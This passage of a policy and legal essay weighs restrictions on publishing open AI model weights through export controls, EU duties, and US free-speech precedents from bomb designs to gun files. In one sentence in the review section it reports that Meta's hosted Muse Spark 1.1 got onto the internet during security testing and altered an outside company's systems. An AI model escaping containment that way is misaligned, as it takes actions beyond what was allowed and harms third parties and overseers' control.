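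NTIA thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to design and stop rival states from building on American models. But they would also hide models from outside scrutiny, slow safety research, and push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries kept releasing similar models, the danger would remain regardless of American policy. A badly drawn rule could also miss existing harm. NTIA considered models with more than 10 billion weights, but the image models that people use to make child abuse material are smaller.

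NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act, possibly by restricting them, if the evidence changed. This advice was about the models of 2024.

### The exclusion for published information

Export controls apply to technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*). In American law, showing a technology to a foreign colleague in the United States may count as an export. Applied strictly, this rule would require universities to apply for licences before giving lectures, so the regulations on dual-use technology exclude information that is already published. Broadly, information is published if the public can get it and is free to pass it on, as with a library book or a file on an open website.

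In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, a threshold no known open-weight model had reached at the time. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule exempted published weights. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights then outweighed the risks.

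Under the exclusion, a developer would have needed a licence to send such a model to one company in Beijing, but not to post the same file where anyone, including that company, could download it. A developer that found the rule burdensome could therefore have avoided it by publishing the weights. Gated download is usually more cautious than full release, but it would not have qualified for the exclusion if recipients were barred from sharing the file, because the weights would not have counted as published.

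The rule had little time to create that incentive. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

Governments can also narrow the exclusion. The American regulations make an exception for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Posting such a file online can require a licence, even though publishing the same information in a printed book would not. A similar exception would suit weights, which people mostly run rather than read, as long as it stayed within the constitutional limits on licensing.

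An article in Just Security argues, however, that extending export controls to open weights would destroy open access, because developers would have to check every customer's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. Both points are right about export controls, but they don't apply to a licence to publish, which would also cover domestic downloaders and wouldn't require the developer to check anyone once officials had approved the release.

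### China's draft rules

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, or of AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government business. Other important large models would need a licence. The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

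The draft also does not restrict hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using controlled Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, but a company would need permission to install such a model on servers abroad. The commerce ministry said the rules were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

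The exemption for technology that is already public protects the DeepSeek models that people have downloaded, but it doesn't cover a new model until somebody publishes it, and the draft seems to treat that first publication as an export. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if those exports needed no licence. According to ChinaTechNews in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. China may therefore be introducing a licence requirement for publishing models, though so far a light one.

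Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights with or without such a law. He infers from the release of models such as Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought China prestige, users and business for its cloud companies, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests might lead Beijing to restrict releases, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the authorities already watch Chinese internet users closely and the strongest models need expensive computers.

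### The June directive and the American review

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two models whose weights nobody could download. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after agreeing to additional safeguards.

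The legal basis was disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that remote access to software had historically fallen outside controls on dual-use exports, and that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter" because it gave no general test for which models need a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* identifies two tests the government might have had in mind. It could control only models that can do something no other available model can, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. The broader test would cover nearly every leading model. Anthropic's defence, that comparable models could already do what Mythos did, relied on the narrower test and was in effect an argument about marginal risk.

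Whatever its legal merits, the order worked immediately because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. The same order, issued for Ergo a week after its release, would have left every private copy working.

The American programme for examining models before release asks developers to give officials access to top models up to 30 days in advance. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. If so, the programme leaves out releases that nobody can reverse, which one might expect a government to examine most carefully. The government has not published the programme's framework, however, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says outsiders don't know which models it covers.

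In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of start-ups. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, got out onto the internet during security testing and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because its weights would be public. The one plausible defence of the exemption is that the best open models trail the best closed ones and so are less likely to have a new dangerous ability. But that is a reason to expect most open models to pass a review, and it wouldn't apply to an open model that caught up.

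### European duties on open models

The European Union lets developers publish weights without asking permission, but its AI Act sets duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even for free. Developers are excused from some of the paperwork if they publish the weights and information about the model's design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Ergo's licence might not qualify, because it requires large companies that sell access to sign a separate contract.

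The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of January 2025. A common rule of thumb for estimating training operations is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. By this rule, training Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a developer releasing it today would have all the duties of a closed developer.

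These duties include notifying the European Commission, testing the model for dangerous behaviour, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft. For an open model, most of these duties matter only before release. Once the weights are public, protecting them against theft is pointless, and the developer may learn of a serious incident only from the news. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can fully comply only for hosted access. The Act therefore restricts the spread of weights mainly if developers take their own test results seriously enough to hold a model back.

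How dangerous a model must be to justify restricting its weights is a separate question. Özcan and colleagues compared the European, American, Chinese and British approaches and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. They propose tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of the risk.

### The first Llama model

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central site having to hold it. Meta asked websites to remove copies. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

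Gated downloads can work if there are few enough recipients, although people often cite the leak as proof that gating doesn't work. Suppose that each approved researcher has a 0.3% chance of leaking the file, through malice or carelessness. With 1,000 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 20, it is about 6%. So a developer can reasonably share a dangerous model with a few laboratories that it knows well, but giving the model to every academic who fills in a form amounts to releasing it publicly after a short delay.

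### Why one release is enough

The same arithmetic applies to developers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and may be wrong. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic person decides for the group.

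Suppose releasing models of a certain ability would do more harm than good, and each developer able to release one has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases a model grows quickly with the number of developers.

| Developers able to release such a model | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
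| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Real developers' mistakes are not independent. Developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will often be wrong together, which lowers the figures. But some also profit from releasing, which raises the figures.

If the ten developers released a model only when at least six of them judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Giving every developer a veto would block too many harmless models. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless model dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

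No single country can impose a joint decision on developers everywhere. An essay in Lawfare criticises the idea that the United States can stay ahead by withholding its best models from others, and notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly the day after the June directive. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) likewise thinks the directive was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. But GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best American models at hacking, so its release only partly made up for the loss of Mythos. A national control is most effective when few foreign developers have caught up.

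MacCarthy wants to address the problem through narrow, technical cooperation with China, like the existing cooperation against child abuse networks and online scams. He would require any model to pass a safety review before it could be sold in the United States, partly to give China a reason to negotiate. AsiaOne reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. These steps fall far short of a joint rule on releases, but such a rule would have to begin with something like them.

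Controls can still have some effect after a foreign release. Khawam argues that export controls can work on published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints", and MacCarthy suggests download platforms and cloud companies, many of which are subject to American law. He compares a dangerous model to a banned gun. Outlawing it wouldn't remove every copy, but it would make the model as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web. Like a takedown, this would deter casual misusers far more than someone planning an epidemic.

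### What a few months can buy

Since other developers usually catch up, most controls on release only delay the moment when a given ability becomes public. The gap between open and closed models is currently several months, which gives some idea of how long the delay might be. Whether the delay is worth having depends on how fast people can prepare.

Suppose a new model lets attackers exploit a set of software weaknesses, and defenders fix 20% of the remaining ones each month. After six months, 0.8⁶ or about 26% of the weaknesses remain, so delaying the release by six months avoids roughly three quarters of the harm. If the weaknesses are in the world's defences against a new virus, and only 2% get fixed each month, the same delay avoids about 11%. These figures are invented, but they fit Amodei's contrast between software and biology. Avoiding even 11% of the harm could matter a great deal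 in an epidemic.

Delay achieves this only if defenders use the time, which requires access to the model or one as good. Hosting the model can give them that access while the weights stay private. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Anthony Barrett recommended that developers start with hosted access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. The host can watch how people try to misuse the model, then test an altered version against those attempts before releasing the weights. It would learn little about rare catastrophes this way, since six months without one is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in fifty years.

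A delay can also give governments time to pass a law or DNA suppliers time to update their screening. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, accepts that controls may gain time, but thinks export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. When a rival catches up, a control meant to keep one country ahead has failed, but one meant to let hospitals repair their software first may already have succeeded.

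The delay burdens lawful users, who must go without the model for those months or rely on a host. The burden is small for a programmer who can use a hosted version, but larger for the people described earlier who can't use a hosted model at all. Because each new generation of models brings another delay, those people are always behind.

### Power and dependence

Buytaert writes on dri.es that people disagree partly over whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. Restrictions could do both. The June directive also gave the US government a share of that power. Businesses in Canada and everywhere else lost Fable 5 overnight because of it, while anyone running a downloaded model was unaffected.

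This matters to any state that builds public services on AI. Most states can't train a leading model of their own, as Schiffer notes, so many adapt one that someone else has published. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, six national projects, including Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, were built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. Others used Meta's models and would need another source if Meta kept its future models closed.

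The main alternative source of open weights is now China. Schiffer argues that restricting American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese weights would merely replace Europe's dependence on American companies with another. Sharma says China gives weights away and then sells the cloud services and equipment around them, and compares this to how the telecommunications company Huawei expanded abroad.

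Depending on published weights is less risky than depending on a host, however. Beijing can stop Alibaba from publishing the next version of Qwen, and the October draft would give it a legal procedure for doing so, but it can't switch off a copy in Warsaw. A country that had built on Qwen would still have a working model, which would slowly fall behind, and some time to find a replacement. If it had relied on hosted access, it could lose the service in a day, as Anthropic's customers did.

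NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that American restrictions might lead other states to impose their own and split the internet into more and less open parts, whereas open releases could strengthen ties with allies and developing countries. Many governments want both openness and safety. In July 2026 the APEC economies, including China, endorsed open-source models "with strong security safeguards", according to MLex's *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026). They did not explain how those safeguards would keep working when anyone can alter the released weights.

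Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The effect on sovereignty would depend largely on how capable a model had to be before the ban covered it. A ban limited to models that can break into networks or design a virus wouldn't affect a national project that teaches a mid-sized model Bulgarian or Polish, because the project doesn't need those abilities. Under the same ban, a ministry that wanted to run a leading model on its own machines to find flaws in its software before an attacker did would have to ask a foreign company for access.

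## Free speech law, from bomb designs to model weights

If the US government stopped a developer from uploading a model, the developer would almost certainly sue under the First Amendment. Someone who used a model to defraud pensioners could not use the First Amendment as a defence, even though he typed every instruction in words, because American courts treat punishing harmful conduct as ordinary law. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host had broadcast a phone call that an unknown person had recorded illegally, and the Supreme Court would not let the people on the call collect damages from him. It reasoned that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish whoever engages in it. This is about as close as American law comes to endorsing the rule "restrict use, not spread". But the call concerned a public dispute over teachers' pay, and the Court did not decide whether the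 same would hold for trade secrets or private gossip.

### Why blocking publication is different

A prior restraint is a legal order or licence requirement that blocks publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court called preventing such restraints the chief purpose of guaranteeing free speech and a free press, though it allowed rare exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

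Judges have practical reasons for this distrust. At a trial after publication, a jury can consider what effect the words had. A censor has to guess the effect beforehand and will usually err toward suppression, leaving the public unaware of what it missed.

A law that punishes someone for having published a bomb design restricts spread but is not a prior restraint. Under American law, it therefore matters whether the government acts before or after publication, as well as whether it targets spread or use.

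The government's reason for objecting to speech also matters. A content-based rule singles out certain subjects or opinions, while a content-neutral rule applies whatever the speaker has to say. In an example from *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, and a ban on broadcasting any such announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to content-based rules, which usually fail, and the milder "intermediate scrutiny" to content-neutral ones.

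| Kind of rule | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Law on conduct that involves no speech | A rational reason |
| Content-neutral restriction on speech | An important interest, and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to |
| Content-based restriction on speech | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| Licence for speech, where officials judge the content | Clear standards, quick decisions, review by a court, and proof that a refusal is justified |
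| Court order against a particular publication | Something close to certain and irreparable harm |

A ban on uploading weights could fall into any of these rows, depending on whether weights are speech and how the government writes the rule. Four disputes over bombs, encryption, DVDs and guns are the main guides to how courts might decide.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons even when a private citizen has worked it out. They offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

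In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. Only five countries had the bomb, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He did not think anyone could build one in a basement, since the work takes a large industry and many skilled people. The magazine argued that the facts were already public. Warren accepted that some were, but found that nobody had published the central concepts or put the pieces together so accurately. In effect, he judged the article's marginal risk by comparing it with what a foreign weapons programme could already find.

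He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage a cherished right, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war. He also saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear secrecy. Like Scanlon, he distinguished what people need to make up their minds from what they need to build the weapon.

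The order lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so other judges need not follow it.

*Progressive* is the best precedent for blocking a release that could lead to mass death, and it fits Volokh's exception for extraordinarily severe harm. It also shows that such an order achieves little once somebody else publishes. Mark and Scher add that the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs had already caused in tests, whereas AI had caused nothing comparable when they wrote. They also say that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks. A government that relied on the Boston laboratory trial, which could not show that AI helped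 novices at all, would have little chance of meeting Warren's standard. It would need much stronger evidence about the particular model.

### Encryption source code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it. Posting the code online would count as exporting it, because foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995.

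In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the appeal court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They objected most to the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered hardly any limit. Officials had to decide an application or send it to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline, and no court could review the result. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the ruling meant that any licensing of expression could delay speech only for a brief, specified period and had to allow a speedy appeal in which the censor must prove the need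 for suppression.

The case established much less than the principle that "code is speech", for which people often cite it. The judges limited their ruling to source code and expressly left out object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs. In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein finally lost in 2003 because the trial judge found that he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

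Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version if it included controlled software. The trial judge sided with the government, reasoning that the code's function outweighed its expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that a medium does not lose protection by being useful, and compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function still mattered when a court weighed the government's reasons for restricting it. The government then had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

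Under that requirement, substitutes would matter in any case about weights. If Amazon could show that everyone who wanted Ergo for an attack could download a stronger Kimi model instead, the government would have trouble proving that blocking Ergo materially reduced the harm. The government would have a better case for blocking the strongest open model in the world.

In Junger's case too, the courts never decided whether the old encryption rules were constitutional. From January 2000, programmers could generally post open-source encryption code online without a licence, as long as they told the government where it was or sent a copy. The change owed much to American software companies, which were losing sales abroad, and to the fact that strong encryption was already available in other countries. Lawsuits added to the pressure, but the government might not have given way to the same lawsuits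 if the technology had been more dangerous.

### The ban on tools for copying DVDs

In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on his website. Eight film studios sued him under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

The Act restricts use and spread separately. It bans both bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools for doing so. For locks that control copying, it bans only supplying the tools, partly because some copying is lawful. A person may therefore be allowed to bypass a copying lock even though nobody may give her a program to do it. Congress targeted suppliers because studios could find a few websites much more easily than millions of people copying films at home.

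In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges agreed that the program was speech. But anyone could run it with a click, and the order targeted its ability to decrypt DVDs, regardless of any ideas it conveyed to a programmer. They therefore treated the restriction as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the studios' interest was substantial, and the restriction did not have to be the least restrictive means of protecting it. The judges also rejected the argument that people needed DeCSS to make fair use of films, saying that nobody has a right to copy a film by the most convenient method and that a critic could point a camera at the screen instead.

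*Corley* is the most useful of these cases for a government that wants to restrict weights. The judges let the government restrict the spread of a tool because of what people could do with it, although the tool was speech and had lawful uses. Hosted access is roughly comparable to the camera, since it too gives people a less convenient way to do most of the same things. The parallel is limited because DeCSS did one job, and Congress had banned only tools designed, marketed or mainly useful for such jobs. A general model has thousands of purposes, so a ban on its weights would burden far more lawful activity.

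Later courts have mostly followed this approach. Mark and Scher list rulings that upheld restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactors, bypassing copyright locks and printing guns. The judges disagreed about whether the software was speech, but all accepted the government's reasons for regulating what the software did. *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency contracts. The seller had encouraged customers to follow its signals mechanically. The New York appeal court went further, holding that words used this way, like a command to a machine, did not receive ordinary First Amendment protection. Weights resemble those signals more than they resemble Bernstein's source code.

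### Files for printing a gun

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit that opposes gun control, test-fired a plastic pistol called the Liberator and put the design files online. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make nearly all of the gun. Within days the State Department warned that publishing the files might violate export controls on weapons, and the group took them down. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times and some had posted copies elsewhere, according to Huang in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

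Federal law generally allowed people to make a gun at home for their own use if metal detectors could find it. The government was therefore restricting the spread of instructions for something most Americans could lawfully do. Officials worried mainly about foreigners and about criminals who would ignore the conditions.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech and the licence requirement a prior restraint. In 2016 the appeal court for Texas refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the requirement during the case. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. They reasoned that the files would stay online for good if the group published them and later lost, but that waiting would only delay publication if it won. The dissenting judge thought that the files were protected speech and the restraint unlawful.

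This reasoning could matter a great deal for model weights, because the first ruling in any lawsuit would probably concern an emergency order. If the court let a developer publish during the case, no later judgment could reverse the release. Yet prior restraint law usually favors publication and treats even a short delay as a serious injury. In 1971 newspapers had daily news to print, and a few weeks' silence might have changed a public debate. Delaying a model by a few weeks does its users some harm but seldom affects public debate in that way.

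The State Department unexpectedly settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. Attorneys general from more than twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge blocked the release. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit removed one of the main obstacles to publication when it held that courts could not review the government's decision to take such files off its list of military items. Responsibility for the files then passed to the Commerce Department, which can still require a licence to post them. Neither this ruling nor the 2016 appeal ruling decided whether the files were speech.

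In 2022 a federal judge in Delaware blocked parts of the state's bans on making and possessing untraceable guns, because they probably violated the right to bear arms, but left in place its ban on distributing instructions for printing the guns. In this case, use received more constitutional protection than spread. The rule that use should be easier to restrict than spread is a presumption about speech, and it can fail where another right protects the use.

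### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights because they work like object code, not source code. Trevino and Nikolich also classify sharing weights as conduct. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of weights as it restricts any other dangerous product.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A game's object code may not be speech, but the government couldn't ban a video game, because people have a right to play it. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using language models at all. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use hosted models. It would matter for users who can't, such as a dissident who is afraid to send her questions to a company. Someone might also publish weights to protest against AI regulation, as Defense Distributed published its files partly to mock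 gun control. The First Amendment would then apply, but Rozenshtein expects the government to win if it has an important reason for the restriction that is unrelated to the message.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes nearly the opposite view. He separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are the data those instructions work on. In a language model, the data represent an enormous body of human writing. Developers choose that writing and decide how much each part counts, much as an editor chooses articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when software does the sorting. Paradis concludes that language models are "pure speech" and that laws against distributing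 them should face strict scrutiny. He does not extend this conclusion to models of proteins or board games.

He answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and music has full protection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would also answer differently from one trained on transcripts from its liberal rival MSNBC, so a developer's choices give a model a point of view.

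The comparison with a CD is only partly apt, because decoding a CD gives back the song the musicians put there, while running a model produces text that nobody chose, much of it on subjects its developers know nothing about. Paradis is more convincing about a model's slant, which can survive training and which governments may want to control. He mentions that Chinese officials check a model's training data and its answers for forbidden opinions. An American rule that blocked weights for expressing the wrong opinions should face strict scrutiny, whether or not the weights themselves are speech.

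Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept this much in Lawfare. Writing a few weeks before Paradis, they argued that safety laws regulate what weights do, not what they express. They were defending a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models either to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions against misuse. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. A law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ruled on it.

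Their distinction is easy to apply when a model acts on its own. If officials block a model because it can take over a company's network, their reason doesn't depend on what it writes. The distinction is harder to apply when the danger comes from what the model writes. Testing whether a model gives correct instructions for making a virus means examining the content of its answers, and Mark and Scher think a court might well treat a rule based on that test as content-based. The government would then have to meet the harder standard in biology, where a catastrophe would be worst and the government's evidence is weakest.

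Someone can think a model's answers are speech without thinking its weights are. Barthold argues that most current proposals for regulating AI are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny, but his examples are rules about answers, such as bans on AI companions for children. Mark and Scher would protect text that people write with a model's help and the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights. Paradis would protect weights more strongly than most algorithms. Experts using the same precedents have reached almost opposite results, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of their predictions.

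No American court had settled the matter by early December 2026. One pending case may affect it indirectly, though that case concerns forcing a company to speak rather than stopping it from releasing a model. The AI company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reports that a federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026 but thought there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and that the case is now before the Ninth Circuit.

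### Designing a licence that could survive

Mark and Scher think that requiring a licence to release a model could be lawful even if weights count as speech. They regard such a requirement as an administrative prior restraint, under which developers need permission but are not banned outright from releasing models. The scheme would need the safeguards the Supreme Court has required of licences for films and other speech: clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Courts might not insist on all of these if the scheme were content-neutral.

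Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The Court did not require proof of an imminent attack, so they think a future danger could justify restricting a release. But the law in *Holder* covered help given in coordination with known terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. A developer that uploads a model for everyone resembles an author publishing a book more than a trainer working with a particular group. *Holder* supports the claim that preventing terrorism is important enough to justify restricting speech, but gives little support for blocking publication to everybody.

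Their proposal would require developers to prove that a model is safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines, but the safeguards it lists would require officials to prove that refusing permission was justified. Where the evidence is uncertain, as it is for biology, who bears the burden of proof decides most cases. A drug-style licence would therefore be highly vulnerable to legal challenge if weights are speech, but fairly secure if they are not.

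Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, because the protections would make the system more likely to survive in court. They would also limit officials' discretion, which could otherwise be used to favour friendly companies or punish critics. A law could, for instance, define the abilities that justify refusal, give officials 30 days to test a model, and let a developer appeal to a judge with access to the secret evidence. The main drawback is that testers might not find a danger before such a short deadline.

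Current American policy offers few such protections. President Trump's order on advanced models rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that this means little if officials can severely restrict models that skip the voluntary review. The objection has some legal support. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission had only advised distributors not to sell certain books and hinted at prosecution, yet the Supreme Court found an unlawful prior restraint. The June directive also resembled the rules that the *Bernstein* judges condemned, because it gave no general test for which models needed a licence. But it restricted access to a hosted service, so a court could rule on it without deciding anything about publishing weights.

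### The same restriction in Europe

Whether model weights count as speech would matter less under European human rights law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to the means of communicating as well as the content. In 2013 the court accepted that Article 10 covered two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, but let their convictions for assisting copyright infringement stand. It would probably interpret Article 10 similarly broadly for model weights and move quickly to whether the restriction was justified. The government would need a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as public safety or preventing crime, and would have to show that the restriction was proportionate to a pressing social need.

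The Convention does not forbid prior restraints, but the Strasbourg court examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), British judges had barred two newspapers from printing a former spy's memoirs. The court accepted the ban for the first year but not after the book came out in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. A European government that blocked a model would face the same problem once a foreign developer released one just as capable. Before then, it could more easily defend a narrow restriction that was based on published tests and open to quick review by a judge, especially if people could still use the model through hosted access.
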